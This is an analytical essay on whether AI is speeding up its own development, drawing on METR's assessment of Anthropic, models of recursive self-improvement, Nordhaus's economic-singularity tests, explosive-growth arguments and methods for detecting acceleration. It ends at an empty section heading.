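METR guesses that AI currently accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration, but calls that figure substantially uncertain. If the old pace is 1 and the current pace is 2, AI contributes 0.8 and other causes 0.2, so the pace without AI's help would be about 1.2. If the current pace is only 1.3, the low end of what METR considers likely, AI contributes 0.24 at the same percentage.

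Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says the company removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up its competitors. According to Cotra, the redactions include METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even a reader who saw it all might remain unsure.

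Anthropic's own estimates are similar. In August it reported publicly that the speed-up from AI was substantial but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version, which METR was allowed to read, gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that the company's July models had plausibly already crossed its early-warning threshold. These estimates agree, but that adds little certainty because they all rely on data from one company.

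METR's figures are nevertheless the strongest evidence so far that AI is noticeably speeding up its own development. Even the low end of the range would be a real acceleration. The public evidence can't establish whether AI has made progress a quarter faster or twice as fast.

### How much faster would the researchers have to be?

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, used the simple model to work backwards from the assessment's result. Allowing for uncertainty about AI's share, Cotra assumed that algorithmic progress must be two to three times as fast as before. Squaring this gives a four- to ninefold speed-up in research labour. Several months of faster progress have also used up ideas more quickly, so Cotra's best guess is that a speed-up of about tenfold is needed today.

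A tenfold speed-up means that each researcher reads, thinks, types and does everything else ten times faster, which is different from having ten times as many researchers. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that if AI gives a company a fourfold speed-up, its managers would be just as happy to lose all AI assistance and have their technical staff do four hours of work in every hour.

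Anthropic reported a productivity gain of roughly fourfold in April 2026, but Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that AI had sped up labour by that much in this sense. Cotra says Anthropic staff now informally report a gain of about twelvefold from the company's internal models. Technical workers in a METR survey reported much smaller gains, between 1.4 and 2 times.

Cotra notes that the twelvefold reports closely match the tenfold estimate, but the match is less impressive than it looks because the estimate depends heavily on how much computing power matters. Cotra assumed that computing power makes up half of research input, while Ho and Whitfill put it at about two thirds. With their figure, algorithmic progress grows only with the cube root of labour, so making it two to three times as fast requires speeding up labour 8 to 27 times, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to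 find.

Anthropic's researchers may be meeting this large requirement by working at more than ten times their old speed, or AI may account for less of the doubling than METR guesses, and other improvements for more. Staff can't easily tell which is true, because they can't compare the company with an identical one that doesn't use AI.

### When acceleration sustains itself

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, first published in July 2026 by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors, examines what it would take for the loop to keep going. Acceleration is self-sustaining if AI progress speeds up without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. In the growth equation, this means the exponent p is above 1 while those inputs stay fixed.

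This is a stricter test than whether AI progress is speeding up. Progress can accelerate because companies buy more chips, and it can get a one-off boost when they start using a new tool. Full automation is neither necessary nor sufficient for a company to pass the test.

The loop has three steps, and Cunningham and his co-authors estimate the strength of each:

1. Better algorithms make AI more capable. Each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
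2. More capable AI adds to research effort. Since the launch of coding agents, each additional point has raised research productivity by about 9 percent.
3. More research effort produces better algorithms. This step is r, the returns to research effort. Efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, which makes r about 1.

With r at 1, research effort has to double for every doubling of efficiency, or progress slows down. A doubling of efficiency adds 4.5 points, each of which raises research effort by 9 percent, for a total increase of only about half. To double research effort, each point would have to add about 15 percent. So by this estimate, AI is not yet improving itself fast enough to sustain the acceleration, though it is close.

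The 9 percent estimate comes from engineers' reports of their own productivity, and the paper calls the whole calculation very rough. The result depends just as much on the efficiency figure. Studies of algorithmic progress disagree widely, partly because some cover only pretraining and others cover all the methods developers use. The next table repeats the calculation with four of the estimates the paper lists, keeping the growth of research inputs at threefold a year and the gain per point at 9 percent. A loop strength above 1 means acceleration sustains itself.

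| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Gain needed per point | Loop strength | Eventual pace, compared with no AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times a year (pretraining of the largest models) | 18% | 0.49 | 2.0 times |
| 3 times a year (pretraining) | 15% | 0.59 | 2.4 times |
| 3.5 times a year (all methods) | 13% | 0.67 | 3.0 times |
| 10 times a year (all methods) | 7% | 1.23 | keeps rising |

In the last row of the table, the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself, so uncertainty about a single input is enough to reverse the conclusion. The table may also overstate the loop's strength. If companies' use of AI agents has been growing as fast as OpenAI's 100-fold figure suggests, total research effort has more than tripled each year, and r would be lower than the table shows.

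The last column follows from the same equations. Loop strength is how much further improvement each improvement eventually produces through better AI. At a strength of 0.5, a 1 percent gain leads to another 0.5 percent, then 0.25 percent, and so on, for a total of 2 percent. If outside inputs grow at a steady rate, a loop of this strength eventually doubles the pace of progress and then stops speeding it up. If the inputs stop growing, progress slows.

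METR's result therefore does not settle whether the acceleration sustains itself. The pace could double because a feedback loop half as strong as self-sustaining acceleration requires has run its course, or because the pace is briefly passing that level on the way to much higher speeds. Telling which is happening would require knowing whether the pace is still rising, and how much of the rise would remain if the supply of chips stopped growing.

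Chan and colleagues also conclude that productivity gains have not reached the threshold but that newer systems are probably approaching it. They cite this same calculation, so theirs is not an independent estimate. The paper with the original calculation reports that the gain per point has been increasing, and it does not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. The 9 percent figure is an average since coding agents appeared, so the figure for the newest models could be higher.

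### A loop five to ten times too weak?

The technology writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, September 2026), he estimated that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, "let alone run away". He credits the model behind his chart of the loop's strength to Cunningham and his co-authors, who calculated that the loop would have to be only about 1.7 times stronger.

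The two estimates come from the same model, so the gap between them must come from its inputs. If r and the effect of better algorithms stay at the values above, Naam's figure implies that each point on the capabilities index raises research productivity by only 1.5 to 3 percent, instead of 9. That is easier to believe if benchmark scores are a poor guide to real research, which is a large part of his argument. It is hard to reconcile with a tenfold or twelvefold speed-up of Anthropic's researchers.

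The November evidence counts most directly against another of his points, that there were no signs of acceleration. That may have been fair given the public data in September, but METR has since found that Anthropic's models are probably improving about twice as fast as before. The pretraining losses that OpenAI published in November also fell faster, though a backlog of earlier research may explain much of that.

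METR's best guesses also imply a larger gain than Naam's figure for the loop would sustain. A loop five to ten times too weak has a strength of 0.1 to 0.2, which would eventually make progress 11 to 25 percent faster. METR's best guesses imply that AI has raised the pace from about 1.2 to 2, a gain of about 67 percent. Both could still be right, because the companies adopted coding agents within about a year, and such a sudden boost can temporarily raise the pace by more than the loop could maintain. METR's low estimate of 1.3, with 80 percent of the acceleration due to AI, also implies a gain of just over 20 percent, which is within Naam's range.

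His argument that real research is harder than benchmarks has held up best. The internal data from OpenAI and Google that Naam analysed in November support it. At both companies, the tasks that models could complete were also more than 100 times shorter than the original *AI 2027* scenario implied. METR's assessment doesn't contradict this, because it concerns well-specified tasks. Anthropic's models could be improving twice as fast at such tasks while improving much more slowly at messy research projects.

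Naam was also right that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, and that better AI may be needed just to maintain it. Cotra's estimate depends on both points, since the required speed-up of labour rises from between four- and ninefold to about tenfold only because ideas get harder to find. But this rising difficulty doesn't show that the loop is too weak to sustain itself, because r already accounts for it.

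METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year. Mowshowitz's extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and Cotra's puts superintelligence at a similar date if the acceleration compounds. Both call the extrapolation naive, and it is, because it starts from one change of pace, measured over one year, with an uncertainty interval that runs from a modest speed-up to a tripling.

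Some constraints are already visible. The Decoder reported that human code review had become the new bottleneck at Anthropic, as expected when AI speeds up the writing of code but people still check it. This bottleneck may be temporary, because a company can let its models do more of the checking as it comes to trust them. The company would then have fewer chances to catch mistakes.

In *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) argued in March that self-improvement is real but loses so much to friction that it won't lead to a fast takeoff, though he expected at least a year of rapid progress. In the table's terms, this is a loop strength below 1. Naam's expectations are close to Lambert's. He predicts "incredibly rapid AI progress by the standards of nearly any other technology", and says that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing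 the same.

### Could AI research go the way of mathematics?

OpenAI wrote in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, as it has in mathematics. The calculations above use the recent past as a guide. If AI's contribution to a field can stay small for years and then jump, an average over the past year is a weak guide to the next.

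Mathematics did change abruptly. Li and colleagues recount that in October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from an internal model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Many came with proofs that a computer could check. OpenAI withdrew three a day later because of a sign error. Li and colleagues caution that these are counts of manuscripts, not independently certified breakthroughs, and that people still had to validate results after the release.

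The comparison is weakest when it comes to checking results. A computer can check a proof with little computation, but testing a new language model architecture requires training a model. If every idea needs an experiment that takes a lot of computation, a large increase in ideas doesn't produce an equally large increase in advances.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects recursive self-improvement to lead to superintelligence by 2030. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) addresses a reader's complaint that someone who used AI at work every day would not see what he describes. Patel largely agrees with this complaint about today's models. He has argued for a year and a half that they lack basic learning abilities and that this limits their productivity, and he rejects the view that a system like GPT-6 could already automate all white-collar work. His forecast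 is therefore compatible with much of what Naam says about the present. They disagree about whether recursive self-improvement will become strong enough to remove those weaknesses within a few years.

AI research may resemble mathematics only in part. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that AI will help most where checking results takes few resources, as when engineers try to make models run faster on existing chips, and least where it takes many, as with new architectures. This could produce a "growth spurt", in which acceleration sustains itself for a time and then fades.

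Suppose training a model involves two processes that each take half of the computing power. If AI can improve only one of them, it can't reduce the total computing power needed by more than half. Some improvements are also limited individually. If the software that performs a model's calculations already uses half of a chip's capacity, neither people nor AI can make it more than twice as fast on that chip.

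## Would a singularity show in economic statistics?

Outsiders see little of how AI companies do research, but statisticians measure the output of whole economies every quarter. An economic singularity is output growth that keeps accelerating because machines replace the labour that limits it. At present a country can add computers and factories much faster than it can add workers, so extra machines eventually bring little extra output. If machines could also do workers' jobs, an economy could grow as fast as it could turn its output into more machines.

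### How easily can machines replace people?

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus argued that the answer depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital, such as computers and software. Rapid progress in computing is not enough by itself to produce an economic singularity, because people still need physical goods such as food, and most production still needs labour, energy and materials.

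The table uses the standard formula with equal weights for the two inputs. Labour stays constant, and output starts at 1.

| Increase in information capital | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.82 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100-fold | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000-fold | just under 2 | 32 | 266 |
| 1,000,000-fold | just under 2 | 1,000 | about 250,000 |
| Capital's share of income after the last step | almost 0 | 50% | 99.9% |

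When σ is 0.5, even a millionfold increase can't quite double output. When σ is above 1, information capital takes over production and earns nearly all the income. Output is then roughly proportional to capital, and Nordhaus's equation for growth becomes

growth rate of output = h + s × Y/K

where h is the yearly improvement in information technology, s is the share of output that people reinvest, Y is output and K is capital. Because the technology keeps improving, Y/K also rises at rate h. If h is 10 percent, the second term doubles about every seven years, so growth keeps accelerating. In a simulation with σ at 1.25 and constant labour, growth went "off the charts" after about 70 years. Wages were then rising extremely fast too, even though labour's share of income was heading towards zero.

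Output grows doubly exponentially under Nordhaus's equation, which is not a singularity in the mathematical sense. His model also contains no self-improving AI. Technology improves at a constant rate, and growth accelerates because of reinvestment. An economy could therefore have an economic singularity without an intelligence explosion. An intelligence explosion could also have only a modest effect on output if σ were low.

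### The part that is hardest to improve

Bottlenecks limit a whole economy just as they limit a research project. If AI takes over half of all work at almost no cost, but every product still needs the other half, all the workers can move to the remaining tasks, which doubles output. After that, output grows only as fast as people get better at those tasks. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018) conclude more generally in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is "essential and yet hard to improve".

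The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* adds that this has already happened with services that are hard to automate. Their relative prices have risen, so they take up more of people's income and weigh more heavily on overall growth. As an example from computing, Charles Jones notes in *AI and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive.

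Such weak links still allow rapid growth. If AI took over nine tenths of all work in the example above, output would rise tenfold, or about 12 percent a year if spread over 20 years. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, modeled the US economy with a σ well below 1 between tasks and found that automation accelerates growth, but remarkably slowly. In their fastest scenario, according to Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), growth reaches 13 percent by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30 percent by then, mainly because of earlier automation. Both figures are several times the long-run US average of about 2 percent a year.

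### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus derived seven tests from his models, one about what consumers buy and six about production, and applied them to US data. He defined the singularity as the point where economic growth passes 20 percent a year.

| What an economic singularity would need | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers spend a rising share on products whose prices fall fastest | The share fell slightly | Fail |
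| Productivity growth accelerates | It averaged 1.3% a year from 1949 to 2014 and drifted down | Fail |
| Capital's share of income rises towards 100% | It had risen by almost half a point a year since 2000 | Pass |
| Capital goods get cheaper, relative to wages, at an increasing rate | The yearly fall slowed from 1.5% in the 1990s to 0.5% after 2000 | Fail |
| Capital grows much faster than output | It grew slightly more slowly | Fail |
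| Information capital becomes most of the capital stock | Software, research and other intellectual property rose from 2.8% in 1960 to 6.4% in 2012 | Pass |
| Wage growth accelerates | It slowed from 2.0% a year in the 1990s to 1.1% after 2000 | Fail |

Nordhaus extended the trends for the two tests that passed and found that the economy would need about a century to reach the singularity. These estimates are weaker evidence than the test results because extending a trend in a straight line assumes that it won't accelerate, which is the point in dispute. In the published version of 2021, he still concluded that the economic singularity was not near.

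One of the failures, on the ratio of capital to output, also means less than it seems to, because a singularity could push the ratio either way. Companies might first accumulate machines, which would raise it, but once automation was complete, each machine would produce more and more, which would lower it. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, which updates this kind of test every month, leaves the ratio out for this reason.

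Official figures could miss some productivity growth, but by William Nordhaus's calculation the error would be far too small to hide growth of 20 percent. The Google economist Hal Varian argued in 2015 that the figures failed to capture an explosion of productivity in Silicon Valley. Nordhaus replied that businesses bought 77 percent of information technology, and any benefit to them would show up in what they produced. Consumers' purchases came to about 2.5 percent of GDP. If statisticians understated productivity growth there by 10 percentage points a year, they would understate the total by 0.25 points, which is enough to matter to economists. (Nordhaus's working paper gives 0.025, apparently an arithmetical slip.)

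### The figures for 2026

Nordhaus's data end before modern AI, so newer data matter more. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), output per hour in US businesses outside farming grew 2.4 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, compared with an average of 2.2 percent a year since 1947.

The quarter on its own looks more dramatic, with productivity rising at an annual rate of 4.9 percent, the fastest since 2020. But quarterly rates are unreliable. About a month earlier, the Bureau of Labor Statistics had first estimated the same quarter's rate at 3.6 percent. GDP growth also varies widely from quarter to quarter. *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (Bureau of Economic Analysis, 2026) reports that GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2 percent in the second. Growth had also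 reached 4 percent in the second quarter of 2025, then slowed to 0.2 percent by the end of that year (Courtenay Brown, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, 2026).

Productivity has grown 2.3 percent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 percent in the previous business cycle. Some economists credit AI. According to Fortune (2026), Stephen Brown of Capital Economics concluded that AI was contributing a lot, because output in information and communication technology rose in late 2025 while employment there fell. Phil Luck is doubtful in *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, because slower growth in labour inputs is enough to explain the whole pickup in multifactor productivity, the part of growth that economists usually attribute to technology. Even if AI caused the whole increase in productivity growth, it would have added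 less than one percentage point a year.

Labour's share of output has fallen to 52.7 percent, the lowest since the series began in 1947. If capital gets the rest, as in Nordhaus's calculation, its share is about 47 percent. At the pace he projected, that share would take another 70 years to reach 80 percent, the level at which growth took off in his simulation.

A falling labour share is weak evidence on its own because it has many possible causes. Nordhaus's measure of capital's share includes depreciation, mineral royalties and part of the income of the self-employed, and its upward trend began around 2000. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) warn in *Is Software Eating the World?* that a few leading AI companies account for so much of the investment that they can dominate the national figures, whatever happens at other firms. Slow wage growth is also evidence against a singularity.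 In Nordhaus's simulation, workers' share of output shrinks, but output grows so fast that their pay soars. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, workers' share also shrank, but growth was ordinary and real hourly pay rose only 0.7 percent, less than a third as fast as productivity.

Investment in computing has changed the most. The five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on capital projects in 2025 and were forecast to spend roughly twice that in 2026, according to Wachter and Wachter in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*. GDP includes spending on a data centre during construction, before the centre has made anyone more productive. US output is about $30 trillion a year, so an extra $380 billion could add a little over one percentage point to one year's growth if all of it went to American producers. If spending then stayed at that level, it would add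 nothing to growth the next year.

The spending shows what the companies expect. Wachter and Wachter note that these firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match their investment, and use the size of that investment to estimate how large a productivity boom would justify it. But the companies can be wrong. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, information-processing equipment has only recently regained the share of business equipment it had in the early 2000s, a period that was not followed by a singularity.

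The laboratory's tracker combines 12 indicators. In July 2026 it rated six as neutral, four as mild evidence of an economic transformation and two as strong evidence, and its overall result was "no decisive evidence". The two strong indicators were capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets. Both were continuing old upward trends. These count as evidence because the tracker compares recent data with a scenario in which each trend stopped in 2010.

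A more specific indicator is the share of spending on electronics that ends up paying for capital instead of labour, traced through the supply chain. At 100 percent, machines would be making more machines without human work. The share is flat or falling slightly.

### The case for 30 percent a year

Economists who take an economic singularity seriously often ask whether "explosive growth" is possible. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) defines this as world output growing by more than 30 percent a year. The table compares that rate with others.

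| Growth a year | Output doubles in | Where the rate comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | US average over 150 years |
| 3% | 23 years | World average since 1900 |
| 13% | 5.7 years | Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, for 2040 |
| 20% | 3.8 years | Nordhaus's mark for a singularity |
| 30% | 2.6 years | Davidson's mark for explosive growth |

A steady 30 percent would be exponential growth, so an economy could pass Davidson's mark without the ever-rising rate that an economic singularity requires.

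The world average in the table comes from Davidson's shorter summary, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021). He argues that AI could restore the old feedback loop between population and technology, because an economy can build artificial workers from its own output. If such an economy reinvested 40 percent of its output, and each dollar's worth of machines produced 75 cents of output a year, net of repairs and replacement, it would grow by 0.4 × 0.75, or 30 percent a year, even without new technology.

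Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, identify three forces that could make growth about ten times faster:

- Doubling both workers and equipment doubles output, and the extra workers also produce new ideas, so output more than doubles. Economists call this increasing returns to scale.
- The artificial workforce could expand far faster than any human population.
- Automating many jobs within a short period would cause a large rise in output, even if it happened only once.

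"Explosive Growth from AI Automation: A Review of the Arguments" examines nine objections, including regulation, bottlenecks in production and the difficulty of making AI systems do what people intend. It concludes that none of them decisively rules out explosive growth, but that high confidence in such growth is not justified either. Land, energy and equipment may be hard to expand quickly, and the economic value of superhuman abilities is unknown.

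If output grew 30 percent a year, it would rise almost fourteenfold in a decade. Even if each unit of output needed 3 percent less energy every year, the economy would then use ten times as much energy. Nordhaus is more optimistic about physical limits because the energy needed for a calculation has fallen about ten-trillion-fold since the first electronic computers. But the energy needed to move a ton of steel has not fallen comparably, and artificial workers would have to move a lot of steel to build power stations.

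The case for explosive growth made by Davidson, and by Erdil and Besiroglu, applies only to AI that can replace human labour across most of the economy, including physical work. Today's systems can't do that, so ordinary growth in 2026 neither refutes nor supports their argument, which includes no date for when explosive growth would begin.

### Inventions take time to reach the economy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect the economic effects to take decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing better AI methods, developing useful products, and adoption, when people and organizations change how they work. Adoption is usually the slowest. Their main historical example is electricity, which did little for factory productivity for almost forty years after the first central power stations. Factory owners first had to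 rearrange their buildings and production around electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor call even technologies as transformative as electricity "normal", so their view allows for very large effects eventually.

Usage data fit this account. Generative AI was involved in 5.7 percent of US work hours in mid-2025, up from 4.1 percent in late 2024, according to The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*. If it made those hours 30 percent more productive, total output would be about 1.7 percent higher, a gain spread over several years. These figures are more than a year old, and AI agents have improved a great deal since then, so the current effect is probably larger.

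But slow adoption elsewhere need not slow AI research. The companies that build the models can use them at once, without waiting for hospitals or banks to reorganize. Bontadini and colleagues similarly distinguish firms that produce AI from firms that use it. Better AI helps the producers make still better AI, but the users must first invest in new ways of working, so national figures lag behind what the technology can do.

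National accounts could almost completely miss an acceleration inside AI companies. Statisticians generally value a firm's research for its own use at what it costs, because nobody buys it. If AI allowed the same staff and chips to make ten times as many discoveries, the recorded value of that research would barely change. Sales would rise later, from a small base. If AI developers produced 0.2 percent of GDP and doubled their output in a year, they would add only 0.2 percentage points to growth, which ordinary revisions can hide.

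However, this lag can't explain a lack of faster growth in the statistics for long. If the developers' output kept doubling every year, it would add more than six percentage points to economic growth in the sixth year. Someone who believes that a self-sustaining acceleration began in 2026 and will soon transform the economy should therefore expect to see it in the national accounts by the early 2030s. If AI research sped up enormously and the accounts still showed no acceleration by then, weak links would be the likely reason.

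Current figures rule out an economic singularity already under way, because no plausible measurement error could make productivity growth of 20 percent appear as 2.4 percent. But they are a very poor measure of how fast AI itself is improving. METR's time horizon has doubled about every three months since 2024, while US productivity growth slowed from 3.2 percent in 2024 to 2.3 percent in 2025.

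## What evidence would tell a singularity from fast growth?

AI's measured abilities have risen sharply while US productivity growth has stayed ordinary, so no single statistic is enough to distinguish a singularity from fast growth. The seven claims range from a fast rise on one measure to a break in human history, and each needs its own test. The last column of the table lists the assumptions needed for the data to support each claim.

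| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it | What the data cannot supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Capability has risen fast | Large gains over several years on the same tasks with the same scoring | The gains vanish once testers exclude cheating and leaked answers | The tasks represent the ability in question |
| 2. It will keep rising fast until a named date | The trend still holds on that date | Results fall clearly below the forecast | Money, chips and new methods last until then |
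| 3. The growth rate is rising | Doubling times shorten several times in a row | One step up, then a steady rate | The chosen scale is the right one |
| 4. AI's own work is one cause | Teams with AI discover more than similar teams without it, using the same chips | Extra staff and chips explain the whole speed-up | Results from small teams hold for a whole company |
| 5. The acceleration sustains itself | Progress keeps speeding up while staff and chips stay fixed | Progress slows once those inputs stop growing | Estimates can stand in for a freeze on inputs that no company will try |
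| 6. It lasts through several orders of magnitude | Returns to research effort stay above 1 through a hundredfold gain or more | Returns fall towards 1, or generation times stop shrinking | The curve keeps its form beyond the observed range |
| 7. It breaks human history | AI changes output, science or institutions far faster than any earlier technology did | Capability soars but the world changes at its usual pace | The measured ability brings power to act, and people agree on what counts as a break |

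### A forecast with a deadline

Suppose someone predicts in December 2026 that METR's time horizon will double at least every seven months until the end of 2028. If the horizon rises less than about elevenfold by then, the prediction is wrong, and people can see that without agreeing on what intelligence is or why progress slowed. The forecaster does need a measure that will still work in 2028, which is difficult because METR's test already has too few long tasks.

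Sceptics can make forecasts of this kind too. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted an S-curve to METR's horizons. They put its inflection point, where the gains stop growing and begin to shrink, at 6 June 2025. The curve missed the measured horizons by about 5 minutes on average, compared with 18 minutes for METR's exponential. The comparison unfairly favours the S-curve, because they fitted it to the horizons themselves, while METR fitted a line to the logarithms of the horizons.

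An S-curve of this type reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. METR's longest time horizon rose from about an hour and a half to two and a quarter hours around that date, so the fitted curve implied a ceiling of roughly three to four and a half hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released the same month as the paper, was about 12 hours. The simple S-curve looks wrong, even allowing for that estimate's wide interval and METR's change of tasks.

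Ge and colleagues also tried a model that multiplies two S-curves, one for base models and one for the reasoning methods that developers added in 2024. Its second inflection point was 6 June 2026. In an update five months later, METR found some capabilities still growing exponentially, which also counts against this model. Ge and colleagues meant both curves to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not to serve as rigorous forecasts. They accepted that exponential growth might continue.

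Their explanation has held up better than the dates they predicted. A series of methods that each improve quickly and then level off can produce steady exponential growth, but only while new methods keep arriving. A forecast of rapid growth therefore also depends on the assumption that they will. That assumption has to hold only until the forecast's deadline, when the result will show whether it was good enough.

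### What a singularity adds to the trend

The singularity hypothesis can't pass or fail in this way, because it sets no deadline. It also makes three claims that a trend line doesn't contain:

- Self-improvement drives the growth. If companies are buying faster progress with more chips and staff, the curve may look the same, but it will bend when the budgets do.
- The feedback loop stays strong while capability rises through many orders of magnitude. Its strength over one recent doubling says little about the tenth.
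- Greater capability changes the world enough to break with the past, which slow adoption could prevent.

Loose terms make it easy to pass off evidence for a weak claim as evidence for a strong one. A research note for METR (2026) criticizes loose use of "recursive self-improvement" for this reason. Some writers use the term for any contribution that AI makes to better AI. Others require feedback strong enough to cause super-exponential growth, or a process that runs without people. AI systems that write code for their successors already meet the first definition, which supports only the fourth claim in the table.

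Anthropic is more careful in its account of AI building AI. It says that the trend, "taken far enough, and given enough compute", points to a system that could design its own successor, but that this is not inevitable. The condition about compute matters because a loop that needs ever more chips could transform the industry without sustaining itself in the sense of the fifth claim.

### Three months of rising growth

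In Ord's example, a measure of AI capability grows by 10 percent a month, then 20 percent, then 30 percent. In the table, these are the rates at the end of each month, and growth could then continue in four ways. In every case, the measure starts at 1 and reaches 1.57 after month 3.

| What the growth rate does after month 3 | Rate at month 5 | Level at month 5 | Level at month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
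| Falls by 10 points a month until growth stops | 10% | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| Stays at 30 percent | 30% | 2.9 | 23 |
| Keeps rising by 10 points a month | 50% | 3.5 | 1,339 |
| Follows a power law with p = 2.1 | 90% | 4.2 | no finite value after month 6 |

The third row is Ord's continuation, which stays finite on every date. The fourth has a singularity at month 6. At the end of month 3, both curves have the same level, growth rate and change in that rate, so even perfect data up to that point could not distinguish them.

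Economists often get around this by assuming a power law and estimating its exponent. If g is the growth rate, the exponent at any moment is

p = 1 + (dg/dt)/g²

At month 3, this gives an exponent p of 1 + 0.1/0.09, or about 2.1, and predicts a singularity at month 6. If growth actually follows the third row, no singularity ever occurs, even though every estimate of p is above 1. Repeating the calculation at month 6 gives a p of 1.28 and moves the predicted date to month 12. At month 12, p is 1.07 and the predicted date is month 24.

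A measured exponent or return to research effort describes only the range that researchers have observed. The claim of a singularity covers the whole range above that, so concluding for or against it requires an assumption about the form of the curve.

Ord still counts returns above the threshold as evidence for an explosion and returns below it as evidence against, but he suggests also watching how the returns change. In the example, an observer tracking the exponent's steady fall from 2.1 to 1.07 could tell long before month 24 that the power law was wrong. This would be harder in practice, because measures of AI capability are noisy and the outcome near the threshold depends on very small differences.

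### How many improvements would reveal an acceleration?

Li and colleagues calculated how much data it takes to detect that growth is speeding up, which is easier than predicting where it will end. In their model, AI improves in separate steps that arrive at random times, and each step multiplies capability by 1 + h. The steps arrive at a constant average rate if progress is steady, but if AI is speeding up its own development, each step makes the next one arrive sooner.

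How much sooner depends on ε, which is the growth exponent p minus 1. Each improvement raises the logarithm of the arrival rate by

ℓ = ε log(1 + h)

With the central estimates for AI research, ε is 0.39. If each improvement is 10 percent, ℓ = 0.39 × 0.0953 = 0.0372, so the arrival rate rises by 3.8 percent with each improvement. If each improvement is 1 percent, ℓ = 0.0039.

The waiting times vary so much by chance that a change of 3.8 percent is invisible at first. But the effect accumulates. After k improvements the logarithm of the rate has shifted by kℓ, and the evidence that each waiting time provides grows with the square of that shift. Adding up the squares over n improvements gives a total proportional to ℓ²n³. The number of improvements needed for a reliable verdict is therefore proportional to ℓ^(−2/3), and the full formula is

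n ≈ (12z²)^(1/3) ℓ^(−2/3)

where z depends on how often the observer may be wrong. For an error rate of 5 percent in both directions, z is 1.645 and the first factor is 3.19. Multiplying by 0.0372^(−2/3), which is 8.98, gives 28.6 improvements of 10 percent each. The same sum for improvements of 1 percent gives 129.

The formula is an approximation that works best for small improvements, so Li and colleagues also calculated the exact minimum. The times in the table assume that capability initially doubles every 4.5 months.

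| Size of each improvement | Formula | Exact minimum | Rise in capability by then | Expected time to a verdict | Expected time left before the model's singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 129 | 130 | 3.6-fold | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 28.6 | 30 | 17-fold | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| 100% | 7.6 | 9 | 512-fold | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |

An observer could recognize the acceleration with most of the expected time still ahead if progress comes in many small steps, but only very late if it comes in a few large jumps.

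These are best cases because the observer sees every improvement and exactly when it arrived, and knows both the starting rate and how large any acceleration would be. The improvements are all the same size and never make things worse, and any acceleration starts with the first one recorded. The observer also decides only once, after a fixed number of improvements. Running the test after every new model would produce more false alarms.

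Real observers lack these advantages. Outsiders see model releases and benchmark scores, and one release can combine hundreds of improvements. Li and colleagues expect, but have not proved, that an observer who doesn't know the starting rate would need about 1.6 times as many improvements. If the size of the acceleration is also unknown and could be arbitrarily small, no fixed number is enough. With ε at 0.05 instead of 0.39, for example, an observer using the formula would need 113 improvements of 10 percent, and capability would have risen more than 40,000-fold by then.

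Even a conclusive result would show only that the arrival rate is rising. In the model, each 10 percent improvement raises the rate by 3.8 percent of its current value, which leads to a singularity. If each improvement instead raised the rate by 3.8 percent of its starting value, growth would be doubly exponential, without a singularity. After ten improvements, the rate would be 1.45 times its starting value in the first case and 1.38 times in the second. Distinguishing between these two cases would take far more data than showing that the rate had risen.

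### A date that stays uncertain

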